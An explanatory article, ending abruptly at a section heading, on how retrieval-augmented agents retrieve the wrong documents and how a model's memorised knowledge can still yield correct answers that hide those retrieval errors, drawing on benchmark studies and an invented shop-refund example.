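# How memorised knowledge can hide retrieval errors in retrieval-augmented agents

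## What a retrieval-augmented agent does and how a retrieval error can be hidden

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up documents before it writes its answer. A company that wants a chatbot to explain its rules cannot count on the model having learned them in training, so it gives the model a searchable collection of manuals, policies and price lists. In a retrieval-augmented agent, the model itself decides what to search for, reads the results, and may search several more times before it answers a question or takes an action such as issuing a refund.

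Retrieval makes up for gaps in what a language model learned in training. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval-augmented agents, describes this knowledge as frozen at training time, so that it lacks later facts and is unreliable on obscure ones. But the model can still draw on that knowledge when it is given documents. A model trained on thousands of shop policies can often guess a shop's policy without retrieving it. If the search returns the wrong document, the model may still give the right answer, and someone who checks only the answer will not notice that the search failed.

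### The search loop

In the older, one-pass design, the system searches once, usually with the user's own words, and the model answers from the results. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a query based on the user's request, and a program called a retriever scores the documents in the collection against that query and returns the few that rank highest. The model reads them and then either writes another query or answers.

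Mishra and colleagues put this in symbols. At step *t* the agent holds a record *M<sub>t</sub>*, which begins with the user's request. The model chooses its next action *a<sub>t</sub>* with a probability π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *M<sub>t</sub>*) that depends on the record so far. If the action is a search, the results *o<sub>t</sub>* join the record:

*M<sub>t+1</sub>* = *M<sub>t</sub>* ∪ {*o<sub>t</sub>*}

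When the model chooses to stop, at step *T*, it writes the answer *y* = *G*(*M<sub>T</sub>*). *G* is the language model, and nothing in the loop restricts it to what it has retrieved, so the answer can depend on what the model learned in training as well as on the record *M<sub>T</sub>*.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), agents searched a collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent could open any of them to read up to 6,000 characters. After at most 20 rounds, the experimenters took the search tools away and asked for a final answer. An agent does not necessarily read the documents listed in its results. When the experimenters put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list, the agents often left it unopened.

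Many agents also act on what they find. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the support desk of a fictional bank, where they can search 698 documents and use tools that change customers' accounts. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The bank's rules for that card, combined with the transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. If an agent missed those rules and followed ordinary practice by freezing the card, the customer would have no reason to object.

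### An invented example

As an example, an imaginary shop refunds most goods within 30 days of purchase, but opened headphones only within 14 days. Both rules are in its consumer returns policy. The shop has a separate returns policy for business accounts, which gives no refund period.

A customer asks whether she can still return a kettle she bought 20 days ago. The agent searches, mistakenly retrieves the business-account policy and answers "yes, within 30 days". The answer is right, but the figure cannot have come from that document. The model learned in training that 30 days is a common refund period in retail.

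Another customer bought headphones 20 days ago and has opened them. The agent makes the same retrieval error and gives him the same answer, which is wrong this time because his refund period ended six days ago.

The search was faulty from the start, but the shop's staff had no sign of it until someone asked about headphones. If most customers ask about kettles, the staff may see a long run of right answers before then, and may well take them as evidence that the search works.

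### What the terms mean

*Parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, is what a model can state using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts (also called parameters). The 30-day convention is an example. Researchers measure parametric knowledge with a *closed-book* test, in which the model answers questions without documents. Scores can be high on familiar material. *CMASS* (2026), a test suite for search agents, reports that one model answered 89.7% of the questions in HotpotQA, a public set based on Wikipedia, without documents, compared with 94.6% with retrieval. A closed-book score shows what memory could have supplied, but not whether a particular answer came from memory when the model also had documents.

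A *gold document* contains the rule or fact needed for the task. In the shop example, it is the consumer returns policy. Test builders usually mark the gold documents in advance. For the bank tasks, Shi and colleagues had two independent reviewers confirm that each task's list included every necessary document and no unnecessary ones. A *retrieval error* occurs when the needed document is not retrieved, or when the agent uses a different document in its place.

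Outside a test, nobody has marked the gold documents, so it helps to ask whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question at all. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that a question *Q* and a retrieved text *C* have *sufficient context* if and only if some answer *A′* exists that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. *A′* does not have to be true. The business-account policy is insufficient for the kettle question because it contains no period. An outdated consumer policy with a 60-day period would be sufficient, but it would lead a careful reader to the wrong answer.

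The last two terms, support and reliance, are easy to confuse. A document *supports* a claim if the claim follows from its text, whether or not the model used it. An answer *relies* on a document if removing or changing the document would have changed the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The document supports the answer, but the model may have already known the answer and then found a document that supported it. The user sees the same words and the same citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Post-rationalisation* is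 citing a document for an answer that the model reached without it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a case in which the cited passage did not even support the answer. Their model first named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The experimenters then copied four words of that answer into another of the five passages given to the model, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still available. Because a few matching words were enough to change the citation, a citation on its own is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

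### Right and wrong retrieval, right and wrong answers

Retrieval can succeed or fail, and so can the answer, which gives four combinations. The shop can supply an instance of each.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right retrieval** | The agent reads the consumer policy and tells the kettle customer that she has 30 days. | The agent reads the consumer policy, overlooks the exception and tells the headphones customer that he has 30 days. |
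| **Wrong retrieval** | The agent reads the business-account policy and tells the kettle customer that she has 30 days. | The agent reads the business-account policy and tells the headphones customer that he has 30 days. |

An agent may also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

Agents answer wrongly after correct retrieval often enough to matter. When Shi and colleagues gave their agents the gold documents directly, so they did not need to search, the best model they tested completed only 39.69% of the bank's tasks, and better search would not have helped with the rest.

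Wrong retrieval matters most here when the answer is still right, because a wrong answer at least gives someone a reason to check the search. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into sixteen types by the stage that caused them. These include missed retrieval and "parametric overreliance", in which the model draws on its own knowledge instead of the documents. The paper's cases come from erroneous responses, so they would exclude the kettle answer, which was correct, even though the search behind it failed as badly as the search behind the headphones answer.

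### Memory is one explanation among several

*Compensation* occurs when the model supplies from memory what the retrieved documents lack. A *masked retrieval error* is a retrieval error followed by a correct answer that memory supplied. An agent can also answer correctly after a retrieval error without drawing on memory.

The simplest explanation is luck. A model that knows nothing will get about half of all yes/no questions right by guessing, and Joren and colleagues list such questions among the cases where models answered correctly from insufficient context. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) estimates that guessing alone would get about 3% of its questions about document collections right. Six models told to guess without seeing any document did better than chance on the yes/no and two-option questions, so some of their apparently lucky answers came from knowledge. In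 the shop example, luck could explain a bare "yes" to the kettle customer, but it is a poor explanation of "within 30 days", because the model is unlikely to have guessed the exact figure.

Partial evidence is harder to rule out. If the business-account policy had mentioned that business customers get 45 days, 15 more than consumers, the model could have worked out the 30 by subtraction, and its answer would have relied on a document other than the gold one. Often a model combines retrieved evidence with memory. Joren and colleagues describe a question about which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to take the actresses from the text and recall the role from memory.

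A search sometimes finds the facts it needs while missing most of the documents marked as relevant, because several documents may contain the same fact and the test's makers may have marked only some of them. In the HotpotQA results in *CMASS*, the model found only 17.2% of the marked documents, which would look like a failed search if documents were the only measure, but it had evidence for 90.2% of the pieces of information that the questions required.

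A later successful search can also hide a retrieval error. An agent that gets the business-account policy first may see that it is the wrong one, write a better query and find the consumer policy before it answers. Shi and colleagues observed that agents with weaker retrieval often reached similar success rates by searching more, though this made service slower. The whole *trajectory* therefore matters, meaning the full sequence of searches, readings, tool calls and replies on one task. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, sorts correct answers by whether they needed the model's own knowledge, gold evidence supplied at the start, or repeated searching.

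Results in *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how much these other routes contribute. Do and colleagues tested eight models in a one-pass system and picked out the questions on which retrieval had missed at least one gold document and the model had also failed the closed-book test. On those with a valid premise, the models still got between 40.2% and 54.2% right. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents also contained the answer, or that the retrieved text gave the model enough to deduce or recall it. Recall would still involve memory, since a passage can prompt a model to produce a fact that it failed to produce unaided. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every right answer after a failed retrieval as a masked error. Joren and colleagues, however, think that prior knowledge explains most of the right answers they saw with insufficient context.

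### How often, when harmful, how detected

Published rates of correct answers after failed retrieval, whether from memory or another cause, vary widely. Do and colleagues found a rate of 55.4% for GPT-5, while *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports 2.2% on 366 questions where some agents found gold evidence and others did not. Instructions also matter. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text and was given true but off-topic passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it knew many of the answers.

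Even if she knew how often the agent did this, she would not know when it caused harm. The kettle customer lost nothing. The headphones customer may send back goods that the shop will refuse, or, if the agent can issue refunds itself, the shop may pay out money it does not owe. The outcomes differ because of the shop's rules, which the agent had not read in either case.

She would also need to detect the error before a customer like him turns up. She would have to test whether the kettle answer relied on the gold document, for instance by removing the document and asking the question again. Marking the answer as right or wrong will not reveal the error, and checking whether the agent retrieved the document does not show whether the answer relied on it.

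## How an agent retrieves the wrong policy document

The imaginary shop's agent used the policy for business accounts to answer a consumer. This kind of mistake can come from the agent's query, the retriever's ranking of documents, or how the company has divided its rules among them. An agent can also find the right document but never open it.

Much of the evidence on policy documents comes from the fictional bank in *τ-Knowledge*, which Shi and colleagues released in March 2026.

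### The bank test

τ-Banking, the bank part of the test, has 698 documents across 21 product categories. They cover fees, interest rates and the bank's internal procedures. A language model plays the customer in 97 tasks, which need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The agent passes a task only if it leaves the bank's database in the correct final state. It must also search for 51 of its tools, which appear only in the documents.

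The best result with search was 25.5% of tasks, achieved by GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting, which lets the model work through a problem at length before it replies. The best result with the gold documents supplied was 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5. That model passed between 17.8% and 24.7% when it had to search for itself, a drop of roughly 15 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.2 fell by 7 to 9 points. Agents were also inconsistent with search, as no combination of model and method completed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts.

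Without the document collection, agents passed about 2% of the τ-Banking tasks, so memory was almost no help on its own. Two of the 97 tasks (2.1%) check that an agent does not invent an answer when the information is missing, which could account for that pass rate. The bank is fictional, so agents cannot recall its rules or tool names. This makes τ-Banking a good test of retrieval, but a poor way to measure how often memory hides a retrieval error. Memory may still have supplied an occasional missing rule when the agent had found most of the documents, and the runs without documents cannot rule that out.

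Shi and colleagues also tried putting the whole collection into the prompt of the models that could hold it, but the best of them passed only about 12% of the tasks. The documents that a task did not need evidently made it harder.

Newer models do better. Shi and colleagues later let eleven model variants choose among keyword search, embedding search and text commands run on the document files, and GPT-5.5 scored 37.4%. Sierra, which developed the test, published these results in its update *tau knowledge* and describes the test there as far from solved. On Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

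These scores are not strictly comparable with the ones from March. According to Barres, one of the test's makers, the bank test is now part of a larger suite, τ³-Bench, which came out on March 18, 2026 with corrections to some tasks. Testers also provide different search tools. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 only keyword search and measured 24.8%. They used that score as the baseline for a memory system their own company makes, so a low score would make the product look better. Even the highest-scoring agents fail about half the tasks.

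### The agent's query

In one of the bank's tasks, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without saying what type of account she means. Many agents assumed she meant credit cards and recommended several, although the collection also described referral programmes for other accounts. A query about credit cards returns documents about credit cards, so the results give the agent no reason to doubt its assumption.

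Shi and colleagues put about 23% of the failures they analysed in a group that combines inefficient search with unwarranted assumptions like this one. It was the largest of the four groups they describe, which together cover a little under half of the failures. The 23% figure is approximate because they had language models write an explanation of each failure and then sorted the explanations into groups.

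The same retriever can do well or badly depending on which model writes the queries. The six agents in the table all used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large. A gold document counts as found if it entered the model's context at least once during the task.

| Agent | Gold documents found | Searches per task | Tasks passed with search | Tasks passed with gold documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
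| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 8.4 | 18.3% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 9.2 | 17.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 14.0 | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 7.2 | 12.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 43% | 18.1 | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 28% | 4.3 | 8.3% | 15.7% |

Opus found twice the share of gold documents that GPT-5.2 found with no reasoning. Both agents searched the same documents with the same ranking method, so the difference must come from what they searched for and how often. But GPT-5.2 on high reasoning made more than twice as many searches as Opus and still found fewer gold documents.

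Oddly, it also passed more tasks than Opus. Perhaps it found nearly all the gold documents for some tasks and very few for others, which an average would not show. Whatever the reason, the share of gold documents found is a poor predictor of how many tasks an agent will complete.

Better queries seem to explain part of the later progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, searches per task fell from 19.4 to 9.1 while the pass rate rose by 12 points. Shi and colleagues cite this GPT-5.5 query as an example: "transfer reason codes customer frustrated demands human medical emergency". It names both the customer's situation and the type of document that would cover it. Older models tended to send several vaguer queries until one happened to work.

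A query can also cover too much at once. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the financing of two companies for which all the top-ranked passages concerned only one of them. The model then answered with an acquisition that company had made, instead of addressing the financing. Among other remedies, they recommend rewriting the query before searching.

### Why similar wording does not mean that a rule applies

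Retrievers rank documents in two main ways. Keyword ranking usually relies on a formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each query word *w* that occurs in a document *d*:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ<sub>*w* in *q*</sub> IDF(*w*) × *f* (*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k* (1 − *b* + *b* |*d*| / *L*)]

Here *f* is the number of times *w* occurs in *d*, |*d*| is the length of the document and *L* is the average document length in the collection. IDF(*w*) is larger for rarer words, so "headphones" counts for more than "policy". The constant *k* limits the benefit of repeating a word, and *b* limits the benefit of being a long document.

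Embedding ranking uses a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is commonly the cosine of the angle between the query's vector **q** and the document's vector **d**:

score(*q*, *d*) = **q** · **d** / (|**q**| |**d**|)

This method can match "send back" with "return", which BM25 would miss.

Both scores depend only on the query and the document. Whether a rule applies also depends on which product the customer has, how long she has had it, and whether the rule is still in force. An agent can add those facts to its query, but the retriever matches them like any other text. For example, a document stating that an offer is not open to business accounts shares most of its words with a query about offers for business accounts, so BM25 ranks it highly. The document is useful if the model reads it carefully,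 but its high rank does not mean that the customer can have the offer.

Retrieval systems often add a reranker, a second model that rescores the top results. The reranker in τ-Banking scored each document from 0 to 10 on whether it "contains information that helps answer or address the query". This score still measures relevance, and a promotion that ended last week could score highly because the instruction includes nothing about dates.

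In the bank test, the choice of ranking method made little difference. Averaged over the six agents, the pass rate was 17.0% with BM25 and 16.9% and 17.1% with the two embedding models. Adding a reranker or an exact text search did not significantly change the pass rate, nor did raising the number of results from 10 to 20. Agents that could run text commands on the files did somewhat better, at 19.2%. Shi and colleagues note that their agents could search without limit, and they expect the retriever to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

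### Policies that differ in product, customer or date

Companies often write the same kind of document many times. τ-Banking reproduces this with articles that language models wrote from a generated database of products, each with its own fees, limits and bonuses. The bank's savings accounts alone run from Bronze to Diamond Elite, and an article about one tier may cover the same points as an article about another, with different figures.

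The differences can decide what an agent is allowed to do. In one task, a customer loses the debit cards for his two checking accounts. His Light Green account is in the bank's entry tier, where a customer must wait 48 hours after cancelling a card before ordering another. For his Bluest account, the agent can order the replacement immediately. A general search for how to replace a debit card would not be enough to determine which rule applies to each account. In the conversation that Shi and colleagues published, the agent ran a separate search to find each account's tier.

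An agent can also go wrong by overlooking dates. In another task, the owner of a design studio wants the agent to pick a business checking account and a business savings account for her. Her requirements leave three of the eight checking accounts and three of the seven savings accounts. To choose among those, the agent has to consult the bank's four promotion notices, two for each type of account. The October notices favour different accounts from the November ones. The conversation takes place on November 14, 2025, two days after the October promotions ended. An agent that finds an October notice and does not check the date will open the wrong account, and can cite a genuine bank document to justify it.

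Superseded policies are harder still when nothing in the text marks them as old. A revised policy usually keeps most of the earlier wording, so the two versions get similar scores, and the old one may rank first because its phrasing is closer to the query. Leung and colleagues recommend filtering results by recorded fields such as a document's source or section. An effective date could also be used as a filter if someone has entered it. τ-Banking probably understates this problem because its documents were reviewed and duplicates removed, which many companies have not done with theirs.

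Repeating the search may not expose such a mix-up. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a system that was looking for the pharaoh honoured by an Egyptian temple. It retrieved material about Ramesses II, whose temple is next door, and gave his name all five times. The correct answer was Seti I.

### Exceptions in a different document

An agent usually searches for what the customer asked about, but the rule that matters may be in a document about something else. One of the bank's customers asks to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank does not open business checking accounts for anyone who has a closed account, so closing the savings account first makes the second request impossible. Closing the personal checking account would then leave him with only a 12-day-old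 account, and he needs one at least 14 days old to open the new savings account.

The agent has to open both new accounts before it closes anything. It can learn this only from documents about opening accounts, but the customer's first request was to close the savings account. An agent that searched for and handled one request at a time, in order, would find the correct closing instructions, follow them, and discover the restriction too late.

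Another customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending. A reader might learn this from the document on credit limits but not from the one on disputes.

The number of documents each task needs adds to the difficulty. Each search of the bank's collection returned ten documents, but the average task needs 18.6, so an agent would usually have to search at least twice even with perfect ranking.

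A retriever can also separate a rule from its context within a single document. Many systems cut documents into passages, or chunks, and rank each one separately. Leung and colleagues asked such a system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The system did not retrieve the passage with the answer, which referred to "the country" without naming it. A retriever could miss an exception in a returns policy in the same way if the policy named the product only in a heading and gave the exception three paragraphs later.

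### Stopping too early

An agent has to decide when it has found enough information, and a general rule can look like a complete answer. If the document containing the rule does not mention an exception, the agent has no particular reason to search for one.

In their later tests, Shi and colleagues found that the weakest agents searched at the start of a task and then worked with whatever they had found, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer added something. For example, a customer who mentions a medical emergency halfway through may fall under a separate internal procedure, which the agent could not have known to look for earlier.

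Longer searches make customers wait. When agents ran text commands on the files, GPT-5.2 on high reasoning took about nine times as long per task as Opus and passed about the same number of tasks. A company that limits searches will save time on ordinary requests, but its agent will be more likely to stop before it reaches an exception.

### Answering without opening the results

Pagadala and colleagues found that when a search returns only short snippets, an agent may not open the right page even when the search finds it. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that search and then answer without opening anything, and tested a rule that prevents this.

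They used three public sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They put 1,000 questions from each set to GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini on minimal reasoning and GPT-5 mini on medium reasoning. They then ran GPT-5 mini on minimal reasoning again with their rule applied, for a total of 12,000 trajectories. Because the questions were the same each time, they could compare the results question by question.

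The program that runs the agent enforces the READ-GATE rule. If the model gives a final answer before opening any passage, the program rejects the answer and prompts the model to open a promising result first. The model and the retriever stay the same.

| Question set | Questions answered without opening a passage | Share of those answered correctly | Gain on those when the agent had to open one | Accuracy on the full set, without and with the rule |
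|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 14.9 points | 79.6% → 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 19.9 points | 64.4% → 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 14.9 points | 34.2% → 43.6% |

On HotpotQA, the agent answered correctly more than half the time when it opened no documents. Some of those answers may have come from snippets and others from memory.

The retriever had generally found the right passages. In the two sets with marked gold passages, 94% of the passages that agents opened under the rule were gold. Inserting the top-ranked passage into the conversation without the model requesting it did not have the same effect. When Roh and Han tried this, accuracy barely changed on HotpotQA, fell by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose by 3.9 on MuSiQue. They suspect that the model makes better use of a passage it has requested, but do not regard this as proven.

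The rule did not help agents that already read what they found. On 100 questions from each set, GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning had the same accuracy on HotpotQA but lost 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. Only the 7-point drop was statistically significant. On those questions, the agent used all ten permitted rounds in 35% of cases, up from 15%, and some previously correct answers became partial answers or refusals.

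GPT-5 mini read more carefully when it moved from minimal to medium reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash read less carefully when it was allowed 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning. Gemini answered without opening a passage more often on all three sets, by 5.7, 24.8 and 42.6 percentage points, and gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per thousand questions.

These were small models answering questions from Wikipedia, and larger ones may behave differently. Answering from a snippet without reading the full document could be more dangerous in customer service, because the snippet may show the usual rule and cut off before the exception.

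READ-GATE also doesn't check whether the agent opened the right document. The shop's agent could have satisfied it by opening the business-account policy. The rule didn't make agents better at using what they read, either. When an agent opened a passage both with and without the rule, it was about as likely with the rule as without it to read a gold passage and still answer wrongly.

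## How a model chooses between retrieved text and memorised knowledge

When an agent opens a document, the text can relate to the model's memory in four ways, and the shop's agent could encounter all of them.

| The retrieved text | Example |
|---|---|
| agrees with memory | A customer asks about a kettle, and the agent reads the consumer policy, which gives 30 days. |
| contradicts memory | A customer asks about opened headphones, and the agent reads the consumer policy, which gives 14 days. |
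| is silent on the point | A customer asks about a kettle, and the agent reads the business-account policy, which gives no period. |
| answers a neighbouring question | A customer asks about a kettle, and the agent reads a policy that gives business accounts 45 days. |

A model can use memorised knowledge to make up for a wrong document only if the document doesn't contain an answer or the model rejects the one it contains. If the model accepted the 45 days, it would give that figure to the kettle customer, and someone could notice the wrong answer. How often memory can hide a retrieval error therefore depends on how readily the model fills gaps in a text and how readily it overrides what the text says.

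### When the text agrees with memory

When text and memory agree, a right answer does not show which one the model used. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral 50 easy questions, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, each with a sentence containing the answer. The models scored at or near 100%, but they may not have needed the sentences, because ChatGPT had already answered all 50 questions from memory.

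The experimenters then replaced the real names with invented ones, as in "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights". Scores fell only slightly, so the models could evidently read a simple sentence without relying on memorised knowledge. When the sentences kept the real names but contained false answers, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, and GPT-4 did too with one of its two prompts.

Even models that had followed false statements in the text often answered from memory when the text was hypothetical, with conditional wording or verbs such as "might". For example, "If Bigos were a stew" does not establish what bigos is, so a model answering only from the text should give no answer.

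In longer answers, models often mix the two sources. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models between 2 and 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe its subject. With 30 or more sentences, about two thirds of the statements in the average answer followed from the text. In one case, GPT-4o received four sentences about the Boeing 717, none of which mentioned its capacity, and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers.

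Tao and colleagues attribute the unsupported third of the statements to memory. But they chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, so some of the supported statements may have come from memory too. Memory's real share could therefore be larger than a third, because their figures measure whether the text supports a statement, not whether the model relied on it. They also found that the models drew mainly on the first half of longer texts, so an agent might not tell the customer about an exception near the end of a policy.

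### When the text contradicts memory

Most experiments have given the model text that contradicts its memorised knowledge, so that researchers can tell from the answer which source it used. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States had fought.

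They repeated this with many questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Their *memorisation ratio* compares how often the model kept the original answer, *p<sub>o</sub>*, with how often it gave the substitute, *p<sub>s</sub>*:

*M<sub>R</sub>* = *p<sub>o</sub>* / (*p<sub>o</sub>* + *p<sub>s</sub>*)

If a model gave the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and another answer 30 times, its ratio would be 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, gave the original answer in up to 20% of all cases, while one trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. The ratio was higher for questions the model had seen in training and rose with model size.

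These results suggested that models often ignore what they retrieve. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, thought this was caused by using a single passage. They trained a model with 100 passages per question and replaced the answer in every passage. Its memorisation ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The same type of model trained and tested with one passage had ratios of 14.1% and 34.8%.

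Training seems to explain much of the difference. With 100 passages, the right answer was in the passages nearly 90% of the time, so copying from them usually worked. With one passage, it was there only about half the time on Natural Questions, so memorising answers helped more. When Chen and colleagues tested the 100-passage model with a single passage, it still relied on copying, and its ratio on Natural Questions was only 1.5%.

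Memory mattered more when the passages disagreed with each other. The model then preferred the answer that matched its memory, and the disagreement barely lowered its confidence.

Retrieval is meant to correct outdated or mistaken knowledge, so invented documents are an odd way to test it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead took questions that models got wrong without any documents and supplied real documents containing the right answers. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and was then given a passage saying he had cholera. Across three models and six question sets, the models kept their original wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They switched to a different wrong answer much more often, about a fifth of the time on average.

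The models were more likely to keep a wrong memorised answer if it also appeared in the document. One passage named Coldplay as the main act at a Super Bowl and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its memorised answer, Beyoncé. Kortukov and colleagues then added the memorised answer to other documents under the label "Unrelated text". With this addition, Llama 2 7B kept 12.0% of its wrong answers on one question set, up from 0.4%. The shop's consumer policy likewise contains the 30-day figure that a model might give for the headphones from memory.

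The more relevant case for masked retrieval errors is one where the retrieved text is false and the model's memorised answer is correct. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They altered the answer in each document by amounts from slight to absurd. The table covers the cases where the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong.

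| Model | Followed the false text | Kept its own right answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

The rate of compensation by rejection (middle column) varies nearly threefold among models of the same period. GPT-4o rejected false text less often than Claude Sonnet did, so general ability was a poor guide to this rate. When the document was right and memory was wrong, all six models kept the memorised answer in only 4% to 7% of cases, much as Kortukov and colleagues would predict.

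Wu and colleagues warn that their documents contained far more errors than ordinary retrieval would produce. These models are also more than two years old, so the percentages should not be applied to current agents. The factors that influenced the models' choices may have changed less.

### What makes a model reject a document

The plausibility of the retrieved text is one influence on which source a model uses. When GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without any documents, it answered 20 mg, though the reference figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Across the whole test, models followed the text less often as its figure moved further from their own answer.

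A wrong policy document will usually give a plausible figure, such as another product's fee or another customer group's refund period, so the model is unlikely to reject it.

A model's confidence in its memorised answer also affects how much it uses the retrieved text. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the word fragments of its closed-book answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model's use of the text fell by roughly 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. A model should therefore be least likely to use retrieved text that contradicts a widely repeated convention, such as a 30-day refund period.

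The researchers used this pattern to correct some of the errors. Their program produced one answer with the document and one without it, compared the model's confidence in each with its usual confidence for that type of answer, and chose the one that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also gave a wrong answer from memory more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

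Instructions also affect which source a model uses. GPT-4 used the documents less when asked to use its "reasonable judgment" than when told to rely strictly on the text. Its confidence also had a larger effect on this choice under the looser prompt.

*In RAG We Trust?* shows that memory may help little when a model is under a strict instruction to answer only from retrieved text. In one experiment, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, received this instruction and three passages per question. After the experimenter falsified all three passages, the model failed on 72.0% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It often declined to answer, and sometimes quoted the false figure while declining.

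A model can be less likely to follow a false document when it also retrieves others. When Wu and colleagues added four documents similar to the query, GPT-4o followed the false text in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%, and kept its own correct answer in 53.5%, up from 35.5%. Agents usually read several documents, so tests with a single passage may understate how often agents reject false text.

Developers can also train a model to rely on the retrieved text. Longpre and colleagues reduced their model's use of memorised answers to negligible levels by including altered passages in training. The model also did 4% to 7% better on unfamiliar questions.

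### How text and memory combine inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector for each word fragment, and every layer adds to it. Most of these additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold many of the associations learned in training.

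Suppose the shop's model has read the consumer policy and is about to write the number of days for the headphones customer. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. As the model processes words such as "refund" and "days", feed-forward layers add associated facts from training, including the common 30-day period.
2. Some attention heads carry this recalled information to the position where the model will write its answer.
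3. Other attention heads find the "14" in the policy and copy it to the same position.
4. The model adds up these contributions and converts the total into a probability for each possible next fragment. If copying contributes more than recall, "14" comes out ahead.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified attention heads in the later layers that seemed to favour either memorised knowledge (memory heads) or retrieved text (context heads). Disabling heads of one kind pushed models towards the other source. But in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that some of the most influential heads contribute to both recall and copying. Disabling such a head to suppress memory could therefore also weaken the model's use of the text.

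On this account, no single component determines which source the model uses. A well-learned fact may add more to the total, which would fit the confidence effect that Wu and colleagues measured. Some methods for detecting which source a model relied on measure this internal activity directly.

### When the text is silent

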